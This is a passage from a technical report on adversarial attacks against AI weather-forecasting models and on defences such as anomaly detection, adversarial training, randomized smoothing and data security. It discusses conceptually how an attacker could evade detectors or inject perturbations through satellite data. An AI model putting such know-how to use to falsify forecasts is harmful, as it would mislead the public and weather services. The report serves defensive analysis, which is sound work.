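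### Looking for a pattern instead of a total

The chi-square test adds up squared errors regardless of where they occur. The attack's strength comes from the pattern of those errors, so a test for that pattern could be far more sensitive.

Suppose the perturbation's standard deviation is 5% of the background error's standard deviation, σ_b. Over 5.5 million values, its Euclidean length is 0.05 × √5,500,000 ≈ 117 times σ_b. A defender who knew the pattern could measure how much of it the state's error contains. Independent natural errors would typically contribute one σ_b to that measurement, so the attack would stand out by 117 standard deviations. If the errors and the perturbation were each uniform within blocks of 100 values, the attack would still stand out by about 12 standard deviations.

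The defender doesn't know the attacker's pattern, but can compute the gradient of the forecast wind over London as easily as the attacker can. In the linear approximation, the change in the London forecast is proportional to the part of the error that lies along this gradient. The defender can therefore check for an attack by comparing the new forecast for London with the one issued 12 hours earlier for the same moment. A sudden rise of 30 m/s would be obvious, and the comparison could also reveal a concealed storm, because the earlier forecast would still contain it.

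Nobody appears to have tested a check for sudden jumps in the forecast on an attacked model. Such a check would raise some false alarms, because forecasts also jump when important new observations arrive. An attacker who expected the check could change the forecast gradually, and Imgrund and colleagues point out that spreading smaller perturbations over a longer period might make an attack harder to detect.

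They also suggest looking for physical inconsistencies, since their attack does not force the altered wind, pressure and temperature to fit together. Real states are not perfectly consistent either, and extreme weather is unusual by definition, so a strict check could reject states that lead to important warnings. An attacker could also add consistency to the loss, and could start from the guided sampling method of Ueyama and colleagues, which steers GenCast towards plausible perturbations.

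Mahendran and colleagues propose continuous monitoring for outliers, missing values and shifts in the distribution of the input. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, one of those they list, compares the distributions of values in two samples. With 65,160 temperatures, it can detect a change only if the distributions differ by about 0.5 percentage points or more at some point. If an attacker adds 0.07 K of noise to temperatures that vary by 21 K, the distribution changes by roughly 0.0001 percentage points. This monitoring would catch crude tampering and instrument faults, but not an attack of this size.

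### Anomaly detectors on FourCastNet

Deng and colleagues tested three general-purpose anomaly detectors on altered ERA5 temperature inputs for their small version of FourCastNet. They first split each input into wavelet components and calculated summary statistics, which the detectors then used:

- The PCA-based detector learns the main patterns of variation in the data and flags inputs that those patterns describe badly.
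- Local outlier factor flags an input if it has fewer close neighbours than the inputs around it do.
- Isolation forest splits the data at random and flags inputs that take few splits to separate from the rest.

Recall is the share of altered inputs that a detector flags, and precision is the share of flagged inputs that are altered. The table shows both for FABLE and three of the other attacks.

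| Attack | PCA: recall | Precision | Outlier factor: recall | Precision | Isolation forest: recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FABLE | 0.07 | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.64 | 0.95 | 0.65 |
| ALA | 0.09 | 0.73 | 0.58 | 0.66 | 0.97 | 0.66 |
| STPGD | 0.14 | 0.81 | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.94 | 0.65 |
| Random noise | 1.00 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0.67 |

Deng and colleagues conclude that detecting these attacks requires more sophisticated methods, such as isolation forest. However, isolation forest's precision is between 0.65 and 0.67 for all six attacks, even for random noise, which should be the easiest to recognise. A detector that flagged every input would have the same precision for every attack, equal to the share of altered inputs in the test.

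The table does not give that share, but its figures limit what it can be. If π is the share of altered inputs, R the recall and P the precision, the share of clean inputs that a detector wrongly flags is

F = R × (1 − P)/P × π/(1 − π)

F cannot exceed 1, so the isolation forest results for random noise mean that at most two-thirds of the inputs were altered. (Each run had 60 clean inputs and 600 altered ones. Using them all would have made the altered share 91%, so the detectors must have seen a different mix.)

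If half the inputs were altered, isolation forest wrongly flagged about 50% of the clean ones, local outlier factor 30% and the PCA-based detector 3%. In that case, all three flagged FABLE's inputs nearly twice as often as clean ones, a weak result but better than chance. If two-thirds were altered, isolation forest flagged nearly every input, and none of the three did clearly better than chance on FABLE's inputs.

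Even on the more favourable assumption, isolation forest would raise about 730 false alarms a year for a service that issues four forecasts a day. The PCA-based detector would raise about 45 but miss 93% of FABLE's attacks.

The attacks in this test did not try to evade the detectors. An attacker who knew which detector a service used could add that detector's score to the loss. Isolation forest has no useful gradient, but the attacker could train a network to imitate it, as Deng and colleagues did with TempestExtremes.

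### Adversarial training

Adversarial training shows a model attacked inputs while it learns. Ordinary training looks for the weights θ with the lowest average loss. Adversarial training looks for the weights with the lowest average loss under the worst perturbation:

min over θ of the average of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L( g(X + δ), Y ) ]

Adversarial training has to run a new attack each time the model trains on an example, because the weights keep changing. With ten steps of projected gradient descent, each update takes eleven gradient calculations instead of one. The increase would be far larger for GenCast, which normally trains on one denoising pass at a time, because the attack on a two-day forecast takes 400 passes in total. Imgrund and colleagues expect adversarial training either to require a prohibitive amount of computation or to reduce accuracy.

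Mahendran and colleagues raise a more basic objection in their white paper for Destination Earth, an EU programme to build digital models of the planet. The objective above pairs the altered input X + δ with the original outcome Y, which trains the model to ignore the change. This suits an image classifier, because a stop sign with a sticker on it is still a stop sign, but a weather model has to respond to some small changes.

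A toy model shows that adversarial training suppresses a response when the perturbation budget ε is as large as the natural variation in that direction. Suppose the true relationship is y = 4x, where x follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and adversarial training fits y = bx with a squared loss. The average worst-case loss is the mean of (|(4 − b)x| + bε)². For budgets below about 0.8, the best b is still 4, so the training does no harm. At a budget of 1, b falls to 2, and above about 1.25 it is zero, so the prediction no longer depends on x.

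A budget of 7% of the background error is much smaller than ordinary changes in the weather. But the attacker can put the whole budget into one pattern, and some fast-growing patterns may vary little in the training data. The objection could therefore hold for some patterns even at small budgets, and finding out how many would require a trial.

Mahendran and colleagues would restrict the training to cases where the model reacts strongly to a perturbation but should not. Finding those cases would require running the altered states through a physics-based model, which takes far longer than an AI forecast. Deng and colleagues suggest training on FABLE's inputs paired with the "true model forecasts". If those are the forecasts from the unaltered inputs, the objection would apply to this method too.

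As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a trial of adversarial training on an AI weather model. The closest evidence comes from ordinary time series, such as those in the Monash collection of forecasting benchmarks. In *Adversarial Robustness of Deep State Space Models for Forecasting* (2026), fine-tuning with about 1% attacked data consistently reduced the error under attacks of the same size. It also improved accuracy without an attack on some data sets, probably because it reduced overfitting.

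Fine-tuning with so few attacked examples would also reduce the extra compute needed, for GenCast from 400 times the usual amount per example to about five times on average. But the models in that trial forecast 12 values from the previous 84. The result is weak evidence of how the defence would work on a chaotic system with millions of inputs, where the correct forecast changes with the perturbation.

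A model's design may also affect its robustness. *Are Time-Series Foundation Models Deployment-Ready?* (2025) compared six large time-series models and found that sparse structure and pretraining on several tasks contributed to robustness. Nobody has compared weather models under attack in a similar way.

### Noise and certified bounds

Adding random noise to the training inputs takes much less computation than adversarial training. *Nipping the Butterfly Effect in the Bud* (2026) uses it as one of its comparison methods on regional versions of Aurora and Pangu-Weather, but to improve long forecasts rather than to resist attacks.

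Training with random noise also weakens a model's response to real changes in its input. In the toy model above, noise of standard deviation ν gives b = 4/(1 + ν²), so even moderate noise of 0.5 reduces the response from 4 to 3.2. This training also prepares a model poorly for an attack, because random noise contains little of any particular growing pattern.

Randomised smoothing adds noise when the model is in use and comes with a mathematical guarantee. The defender runs the model many times with different noise added to the input and takes the most common answer. *Position* (2025), a critical paper on such guarantees, gives the radius within which that answer can't change:

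r = (σ/2) × ( Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂) )

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, p₁ is a lower bound on the probability of the most common answer, p₂ is an upper bound on the probability of the second most common answer, and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve.

For a weather forecast, the guaranteed answer could be whether a storm hits London. If 99% of the forecasts made from noisy inputs show no storm, that answer holds for any perturbation with a Euclidean length of up to r = 2.33σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the added noise. This guarantee is nearly useless for weather because the limit applies to the length of the whole perturbation, and the GenCast attack alters about 11 million values in two states. If the changes have a standard deviation of 0.05σ_b, where σ_b is the standard deviation of the background error, the perturbation's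 length is 0.05σ_b × √11,000,000 ≈ 166σ_b. To guarantee the forecast against it, the defender would have to add noise with a standard deviation of about 71σ_b. If σ_b is 1 K, this means random temperature changes of about 71 K, and no model could forecast from such an input.

Noise that varies smoothly from place to place would help. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) describes versions of the method that give guarantees for regions other than balls. If the noise and the perturbation were both uniform within blocks of 100 values, the noise would still need to be seven times the background error, which is far too much.

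The same difficulty is less severe for images because they have fewer values. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) reports a classifier with a guaranteed accuracy of 49% on ImageNet, a standard set of photographs, for perturbations of length up to 0.5. Spread evenly over an image of 224 × 224 pixels in three colours, a perturbation of length 0.5 changes each value by about 0.13% of the pixel range. The paper also notes that the added noise must be much larger than the perturbations it protects against.

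The long computing time of randomized smoothing is a smaller obstacle for weather forecasting than for most uses. *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) names it as the method's main weakness. To show with 95% confidence that at least 99% of noisy forecasts are free of storms, a defender needs about 300 forecasts, all without a storm. Pangu-Weather could run them in seven minutes.

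*Robust Probabilistic Time Series Forecasting* (2022) extends smoothing to models that forecast probabilities, with guarantees for additive perturbations. Its method is the closest published one to what GenCast would need, but it was not designed for weather models.

Arif and colleagues tested no defence but expect formal verification to be vital. Verification methods calculate limits on the output that hold for every input within the perturbation budget, often by passing ranges of values through the network layer by layer. These ranges tend to become wider than the true range of values. For example, if x lies between −0.1 and 0.1, a simple method that treats the two terms of x − x separately gives a range from −0.2 to 0.2, although the answer is always zero. The excess width builds up over the layers, and a ten-day GraphCast forecast runs the whole network 40 times. Imgrund and colleagues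 write that no certifiably robust weather model exists yet.

Even a successful guarantee could be the wrong one, because a forecast should change wherever the real atmosphere would.

### A second model as a check

Imgrund and colleagues consider it insufficient to run a physics-based model as a check whenever an AI model forecasts extreme weather. An attack that conceals a storm would not trigger the check, because the forecast would look ordinary. When the two models disagree about a predicted storm, the AI model may be right, since AI models have sometimes predicted extreme events earlier and more accurately than physics-based models.

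Running a physics-based model alongside the AI model for every forecast could reveal storms that an attack has concealed, but usually only if the attack depends on faults in the AI model. Both models would usually start from the same altered state, so the physics-based forecast would reproduce the effect of any attack that uses a real instability in the atmosphere. Running both would also give up the savings that made the AI model attractive.

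Doyle and Lloveras found correlations of 0.7 or more between AI and physics-based sensitivities, which suggest how often this might happen. In the linear approximation, if the two models are equally sensitive overall, a perturbation along the AI model's gradient moves the physics-based forecast at least 70% as far as it moves the AI forecast. Finely detailed perturbations would probably transfer less well.

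Mahendran and colleagues argue that attacks on physics-based systems are infeasible because computing the perturbations would take too much time and money. An attacker could save most of that time and money by computing the perturbations on an AI model, as Pu and colleagues did when they used FuXi to disrupt typhoon forecasts in WRF.

An ensemble of several AI models has a similar weakness. Mahendran and colleagues suggest that a perturbation small enough to pass as natural noise might fool one model but not all of them, and that wide disagreement could serve as a warning. This would help against an attacker who prepared for only one model. An attacker with the gradients of all k models could combine them. If the gradients have equal length and a correlation of c with each other, the smallest perturbation that moves every forecast by the same amount is longer than the one for a single model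 by a factor of

√( k / (1 + (k − 1)c) )

The factor is 1.22 for three models with c = 0.5. It never exceeds 1/√c, however many models the service adds, and this limit is about 1.2 for c = 0.7 and 2.2 for c = 0.2. An ensemble of public models would therefore only modestly increase the size of the perturbation an attacker needs. The attacker might not need gradients from every model, since Vonich and Hakim's referee method requires only running the second model forwards.

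### Trusted data

Of the proposed defences, only securing the observations also protects against perturbations that exploit a real instability, because it keeps the false starting state from reaching any model. Imgrund and colleagues argue that weather services should delay large-scale use of AI models unless they can fully trust their data sources. For military and space operations, they recommend using only trusted and carefully validated observations. Mahendran and colleagues list the necessary measures, including access controls, encrypted processing of satellite data and separate security zones within a data centre.

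Nearly one hundred satellites from many countries contribute to forecasts. Excluding the less trusted ones would make every forecast somewhat less accurate, to prevent an attack that nobody has yet observed. An attack could also still come through a trusted operator that doesn't know it has an intruder in its systems.

Protecting only the instruments near an important city would not be enough. *Robust Multivariate Time-Series Forecasting* (2022) describes indirect attacks, which change the forecast of one series by altering other, related series. Hakim and Agrawal showed in an experiment with Hurricane Fiona that weather models are vulnerable to the same approach.

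### Withholding the weights

The published attacks need gradients, so developers could hinder them by keeping their models' weights secret. Imgrund and colleagues estimate that a black-box attack takes at least 1,000 queries. An outsider can't submit inputs to a weather service's own system and has to wait for each new forecast. At one forecast every 12 hours, 1,000 queries would take 500 days.

An attacker could instead train a copy of the secret model on its published forecasts. Imgrund and colleagues expect this to be slow because the attacker can't choose the inputs. It may be faster than they suggest for a model like GraphCast, because each ten-day forecast contains 40 pairs of input and output. Four forecasts a day would give about 58,000 pairs in a year, as many as there are six-hourly states in the 40 years of ERA5 that GenCast was trained on. This works only if the service publishes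 every variable at every step. Successive pairs are also very similar, so they hold less information than the same number of independent pairs would.

The attacker might not need a copy of the model, because perturbations computed on one model sometimes work on another. The protection secrecy offers depends largely on how well a targeted attack transfers to a secret model, which is unknown.

Secrecy also hinders science, since the experiments on heat waves, hurricanes and errors in ERA5 all relied on open models. Mahendran and colleagues describe a trade-off between transparency and security, but they do not recommend closing the models, and they note that an attacker who knows the model still has to break into a system to alter the data. Weights that are already public can't be withdrawn, so secrecy could protect only new models. A compromise would be to publish the main model and keep a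 different one private as a check, so that an attacker could not tune the perturbation to both.

### Testing against an attacker who adapts

Mahendran and colleagues recommend red-teaming, in which a service appoints its own team of attackers to look for weaknesses. They cite guidance from the US standards institute NIST that red-teaming is one of the main ways to evaluate defences because benchmarks for this kind of attack are lacking. Red-teaming finds problems but doesn't fix them, and a failed attack is little evidence of robustness if the team used a weak method. For example, testing with AdvDM would have made GenCast look robust to false storms and rain.

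Imgrund and colleagues likewise want developers to test new models against attacks such as theirs, hoping to raise the amount of noise an attacker needs. *Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Wind Power Forecasts* (2023) offers a useful measure for such tests, a score that is close to 1 only if the attack neither makes the forecast inaccurate nor brings it close to the attacker's target. A weather version would also need to check the model's accuracy without an attack and its response to real instabilities, because otherwise a model that ignored small changes could score well.

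In the published tests on weather models, the attacker did not adapt to the detector. The GenCast attack limits the size of its noise but does not use the chi-square test's result, and FABLE was not tuned against any of its three detectors. For ordinary time series, *Adversarial Robustness of Deep State Space Models for Forecasting* also measures attacks made against particular detectors. The forecast errors were larger with a detector based on the size of the change than with one based on a neural network, but the two had different false-alarm rates, so the comparison does not show which is better.

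A comparable test for weather would give the attacker access to the detector, the earlier forecasts and every public model in the ensemble, and measure how much larger the perturbation has to be to succeed. The most promising defences to test this way seem to be comparing successive forecasts, since an attacker would have to sustain the deception over several of them, and keeping one model private, since the attacker would have to rely on the perturbation transferring to an unknown model.

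## How close the experiments come to real forecasting systems

In all the published attacks on AI weather models, the attacker directly controls gridded weather maps. An outsider could at most tamper with measurements and would then depend on data assimilation to carry the changes into the grid.

The papers' wording can obscure this gap. Imgrund and colleagues call their altered grids "adversarial observations", and Deng and colleagues describe the input to a weather model as observations at gridded locations. Arif and colleagues perturb ERA5 states. Imgrund and colleagues acknowledge that a real attacker would have to alter the observations themselves, but argue that their noise limit keeps the attack realistic.

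### From a measurement to the grid

According to *From space to forecast* (Modigliani, Sandu and colleagues, 2026), ECMWF receives around 800 million observations a day and makes about 60 million of them available to its forecasting system after quality control. Most of the 60 million come from around 90 satellite instruments.

The main check compares each reading with an earlier short-range forecast for the same time and place. ECMWF calls the difference a background departure (Dahoui, English and colleagues, 2026, *Behind every forecast*). The reading has not yet influenced that forecast, so the comparison is a fair test of a single false value. It is a weaker test when an instrument has sent false values for days, because the earlier false values may already have shifted the forecast towards the later ones.

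ECMWF also tracks these departures over time for each instrument, data type and area. An automatic system flags unusual statistics. According to separate ECMWF documentation by Dahoui, it grades them by how far they are from the expected values and raises the grade if they persist over many assimilation cycles. Staff compare the results with those of other weather centres that use the same observations, which helps them tell a faulty instrument from a fault in their own processing. They can then correct the data or stop using them.

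Satellite instruments also have systematic errors. Weather stations, balloons, aircraft, ships and buoys help to reveal these errors and keep the assimilation close to direct measurements. If an instrument reads 0.5 °C too warm on average, ECMWF can subtract 0.5 °C from its readings. This bias correction would remove a constant shift that an attacker added, but probably not the GenCast perturbation, which averages zero over the globe.

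Data assimilation then weighs the accepted readings against each other and against the short forecast. In the thermometer example from the start of this report, the forecast had a typical error of 1 °C and the thermometer 2 °C, so the thermometer's weight was 0.2. Falsifying that reading by 1 °C would move the grid value by 0.2 °C, and less if other instruments observed the same place.

### One satellite among a hundred

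Imgrund and colleagues argue that someone who controls one satellite could introduce perturbations as large as their budget allows. About 100 satellites contribute to ECMWF's data assimilation, so on average each accounts for roughly 1% of the total observation error. Observation error is typically larger than background error, so they treat 1% of the background error as a cautious estimate of what one satellite could add, and set their limit even lower, at 0.25%.

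The count of 100 satellites is uncertain. The paper takes it from the documentation for ERA5, which covers decades of observations, so the count may include satellites that no longer operate. ECMWF's figure of around 90 refers to instruments, and one satellite can carry several. If there are fewer than 100 satellites, each has more influence.

A bigger problem is that a satellite's share of the total error is not its share of influence on the grid. A false reading affects the grid only in proportion to its weight. Suppose that m satellites observe the same place, each with an independent error of 2 °C, and that the background error is still 1 °C. The weight of each satellite is then

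(1/4) / (1 + m/4) = 1 / (m + 4)

The table shows how much one satellite's reading would have to change to move the grid value by 0.0025 °C or by 0.07 °C. The smaller shift is literally 0.25% of the background error, while the larger is 7% of it, which fits the paper's detection results better.

| Satellites observing the place | Weight of each | Change needed for 0.0025 °C | Change needed for 0.07 °C |
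|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 0.01 °C | 0.35 °C |
| 10 | 7.1% | 0.04 °C | 0.98 °C |
| 100 | 1.0% | 0.26 °C | 7.3 °C |

On the literal reading, one satellite could produce a perturbation of the required size in every row by changing its data by much less than their usual error. On the 7% reading, it could still do so if ten satellites observed the place, but if a hundred did, it would have to change its data by more than three times the usual error, which would be easy to notice.

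The paper's average of 1% corresponds to the last row, but a hundred satellites are unlikely to observe one place within a few hours. A polar-orbiting satellite passes over a given point about twice a day, and a geostationary satellite covers only one side of the Earth. One satellite's weight therefore varies widely from place to place and is probably highest over oceans and other remote areas, where measurements are sparse.

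The example also leaves out neighbouring readings. A satellite takes many readings close together, and their effects would add up if an attacker shifted them all in the same direction. A broad perturbation would therefore be easier to produce than the table suggests, but this would not help with one that alternates between neighbouring points.

Tampering with one satellite might be easier to detect than the paper's test on the finished grid implies, because all the false data would come from the same source. In the ten-satellite case, the background departures normally have a variance of 1² + 2² = 5, and random-looking changes of 0.98 °C would raise it by 19%. With a 5% false-alarm rate, about 700 independent readings would be enough to detect this rise 95% of the time. Around 90 instruments supply 60 million observations a day, or several hundred thousand each on average.

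That estimate favors the defender because real errors vary with the weather and sensor age. Staff might also mistake the tampering for an ordinary fault, but if they then stopped using the instrument's data, the attack would still end.

### Whether one satellite could produce the pattern

Even a perturbation of the right size has little effect if its pattern is wrong. GenCast takes 84 values at each grid point, and an attacker can adjust each one separately. Satellites detect radiation, and the temperature and humidity of the air below are inferred from its strength at different wavelengths. ATMS, a microwave instrument on several US satellites, has 22 channels, each of which responds to a deep layer of the atmosphere.

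An instrument can still affect variables it doesn't sense. ECMWF's *New observations April* (2026) lists temperature, humidity and winds as the main impact of HIRAS-2, an infrared instrument on the satellite FY-3E whose data ECMWF began using in June 2026. Data assimilation can estimate winds from how moisture moves between readings. One satellite could therefore influence most of GenCast's input variables, but not set each of them independently.

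By a rough calculation, an attacker who could change the 84 values at a point only through 22 readings would keep about half of the attack's effect. Every possible change would be a combination of 22 fixed patterns. If those patterns had no particular relation to the attack's gradient, they would capture about 22/84, or 26%, of its squared length, and in the linear approximation the remaining effect would be the square root of that, about 51%. Infrared instruments have many more channels, but these overlap heavily.

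The real loss could be much larger or smaller, because data assimilation also spreads each change over neighbouring points and keeps wind and pressure roughly in balance. An attack that depended on fine or unbalanced detail would lose most of its effect, while one that used a broad, balanced pattern might lose little. Imgrund and colleagues do not break their perturbations down by scale, so it is unclear which applies. Pu and colleagues' typhoon experiments suggest that broad patterns can work, although their perturbations were about as large as normal analysis errors.

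The attack alters GenCast's two input states separately. In a real system, an attacker could not choose the two perturbations independently, because the first state leads to the short forecast that helps form the second.

### The missing experiment

As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have passed altered observations through data assimilation and then run an AI weather model from the result. The mathematics for designing such an attack already exists. In its simplest form, data assimilation computes

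xₐ = x_b + K(y − Hx_b)

Here x_b is the short earlier forecast, y holds the observations, H converts grid values into what the instruments should read, K holds the weights, and xₐ is the new estimate, called the analysis. If J is a feature of the forecast, its gradient with respect to the observations is

∇ᵧJ = Kᵀ ∇ₓJ

With a single thermometer, K is 0.2, so raising the thermometer's reading by one degree raises the grid temperature by 0.2 degrees. If the forecast wind rises by 3 m/s for each degree on the grid, it rises by 0.6 m/s for each degree on the thermometer.

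K is far too large to write out for a global system. *Low-rank Approximations for Computing Observation Impact in 4D-Var Data Assimilation* (2013) describes the calculation for 4D-Var, ECMWF's method, which fits a model run to observations spread over several hours. First, an adjoint run gives the sensitivity of the forecast to the analysis. Next, solving a very large system of equations accounts for how the assimilation balances its sources. This step takes most of the computing time. A tangent linear run then carries the result forward to the time of each observation, and the final step converts it into the quantity measured and scales it by the observation's expected error.

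An outsider would need a good copy of the assimilation system, its error estimates and much of the other data. Weather centres already have these. According to *Using data assimilation tools to dissect GraphDOP*, many have used related calculations for decades to find out which observations improve their forecasts. A centre could therefore run the missing test by altering one satellite's data by no more than their usual error, applying its normal checks, and measuring how much the AI forecast changed.

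### Deadlines, rival forecasts and queries

An attacker would also have to keep up with a service that regularly replaces its forecasts. ECMWF's AIFS became operational on 25 February 2025, according to *An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (2025). It runs four times a day alongside the physics-based model (Lang, Alexe and colleagues, *AIFS*, 2024). If an attack produced a false forecast of a storm two days ahead, the service would issue about eight new forecasts before the storm was due.

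New observations would also weaken the perturbation. In the ten-satellite example, the short forecast has a weight of 1/(1 + 10/4), or 29%, so only 29% of an earlier change would remain in the next analysis unless it had grown in the meantime. The attacker would probably have to keep tampering, which would give ECMWF's checks for persistent anomalies more time to detect it. Imgrund and colleagues point out that persistence could also help the attacker, because data assimilation carries the effect of past observations forward.

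Forecasters can compare AIFS with the physics-based model and with forecasts from other centres. But AIFS results come out before the physics-based model's, so an energy trader who acted on them at once would not yet have the matching physics-based forecast.

Secrecy about the model would slow an attacker much more. A black-box attack with 1,000 queries would take 500 days at one forecast every 12 hours, or 42 days at one forecast an hour. Each query would also require tampering with real observations, and the weather would have changed by the next one. So the attacker would need a single perturbation that worked in many weather situations, and nobody has shown that one exists for these models.

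These limits don't protect a model whose weights are public, because an attacker can test perturbations on a private copy as often as they like. Mahendran and colleagues note that ECMWF regularly publishes its models, so attackers have little reason to steal one. The private copy must still match the version in use, and services retrain their models. Nobody has measured how well an attack transfers from one version to the next.

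### Forecasts made directly from observations

Some newer models bypass part or all of data assimilation. *Artificial intelligence pathways from weather to climate* (2026) calls this a more radical direction than improving assimilation and names GraphDOP and Aardvark Weather as examples.

Google's WeatherNext 3, which is already operational, takes some observations directly. Rasp, Babenko and colleagues (2026), in *WeatherNext 3*, list its inputs as two conventional analyses and the 12 latest hourly images from geostationary satellites, each with 11 channels. These inputs let it issue a new forecast every hour. An altered image would reach the network without passing through data assimilation, although the model would still have the analyses as a second source. The images improve forecasts mainly at short lead times, particularly for rain, so an attack through them would probably have the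 most effect on those forecasts. Nobody appears to have published such an attack.

ECMWF has gone further with AI-DOP, which uses no analysis. *From observations to forecasts* (2026), published on 3 November, describes a prototype that runs in real time. Two versions run every day, one with a grid spacing of about 100 km and the other about 30 km. Before each forecast, the model works through the latest 30 hours of observations in six-hour blocks. It uses data from several microwave and infrared instruments, satellite measurements of wind, and readings from weather stations, ships, buoys, balloons and aircraft.

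AI-DOP has no separate step that weighs a suspicious reading against a physics-based forecast, so the network has to learn how much to rely on each source. Observations still go through ECMWF's usual initial processing, but ECMWF lists real-time quality control as one of the challenges. The system receives new data every ten minutes and could in principle issue forecasts every half hour, which would leave people even less time to investigate an anomaly.

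Removing data assimilation also makes an attacker's gradient much easier to compute. The attacker doesn't have to reproduce K and can use ordinary backpropagation to compute the forecast's gradient with respect to the observations. AI-DOP first places its observations on a grid, so the attacker would also have to differentiate that step, but this should be much simpler than differentiating 4D-Var.

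ECMWF researchers have already computed such gradients for GraphDOP, an earlier model in the same programme. For a storm that reached Ireland in November 2022, they calculated how the forecast pressure there depended on individual satellite readings. For a one-day forecast, the most influential readings lay just west of Ireland, near the storm. For two- and three-day forecasts, they lay further west, around the low-pressure systems moving towards Ireland. The researchers used a reduced version of GraphDOP and ran the calculations on a single graphics processor.

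They also estimated how much each observation changed the forecast error:

impactᵢ ≈ dᵢ × (gᵢ + gᵢ′) / 2

where dᵢ is the difference between the observation and the value expected from the previous forecast, and gᵢ and gᵢ′ are the gradients of the error before and after the model receives the new data. A negative impact means that the observation improved the forecast. Some microwave channels helped a great deal and two made the forecast worse, which is another reason not to assume that every satellite has an average influence. Observations near the end of the input period had the largest effect, so an attacker might need to alter only the latest data.

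For near-surface wind, the most surprising observations had less impact than moderately surprising ones. GraphDOP may have learned to give less weight to extreme outliers, a crude form of quality control. This would not stop an attacker who kept every change small.

Before issuing a storm warning, forecasters could use the same gradients defensively to check whether it depends on many independent instruments or mostly on one. The researchers suggest using the impact scores for quality control, but calculating a score requires a later measurement of the weather to show whether the forecast was wrong. The scores could therefore expose a bad source in time to protect later forecasts, but not the first one it affects.

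### Known incidents

No publicly known attack has used an adversarial perturbation against a working weather service, but people have hacked weather agencies and tampered with instruments. In 2014, the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration confirmed that intruders had compromised four of its websites. Its response interrupted some services, but no public evidence shows that the intruders altered observations or forecasts.

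In April 2026, a weather station at Charles de Gaulle Airport in Paris recorded two suspicious jumps in temperature. News outlets reported that the jumps had led to large payouts for people who had bet that the temperature would reach 22 °C, when it was actually around 18 °C. Members of a French climate association noticed the anomalies by chance. The case shows that falsifying weather data can be profitable, and that an outsider may notice before any official check detects it. It doesn't show that anyone can steer a forecast, because the gamblers needed only to change the reading itself.

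Mahendran and colleagues also list motives for manipulating forecasts, including influencing public opinion, insurance costs and commodity prices. They write that attacks on AI forecasts have occurred only in theoretical settings. Crude or repeated attacks would probably have been noticed, but a single subtle one could pass for an ordinary forecast error.

### Whether to delay deployment

Imgrund and colleagues want weather services to delay large-scale use of AI models unless the services can fully trust their data sources. They consider the attack probably too difficult for ordinary criminals but promising for a government. Their strongest argument is that forecasts depend on satellites run by many countries, and an operator could falsify its own data without breaking into any system.

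Mahendran and colleagues reach a milder conclusion. They wrote their white paper under a contract with ECMWF, though it gives only their own views. They argue that an attack would take substantial expertise and sustained effort, and recommend monitoring, stronger security and voluntary codes of conduct. They agree that a state might manipulate its own satellites, and they warn that even the possibility of an attack could reduce trust in forecasts.

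For models that start from a conventional analysis, the white paper's view fits the evidence better. Nobody has shown that one satellite could produce the GenCast perturbation, and an attacker would have to get past quality control and keep the deception going over several forecasts. Delay would also mean relying on less accurate forecasts, since AIFS outperforms ECMWF's physics-based model for most variables and lead times. It would not remove the risk either, because a false starting state can also cause errors in a physics-based model's forecast.

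There is more reason for caution with models that take observations directly. An attack would take considerably less effort than the white paper assumes if the attacker had the weights of such a model and could compute how each reading affects the forecast. AI-DOP is still a prototype, so ECMWF could test it with falsified observations before forecasters rely on it.
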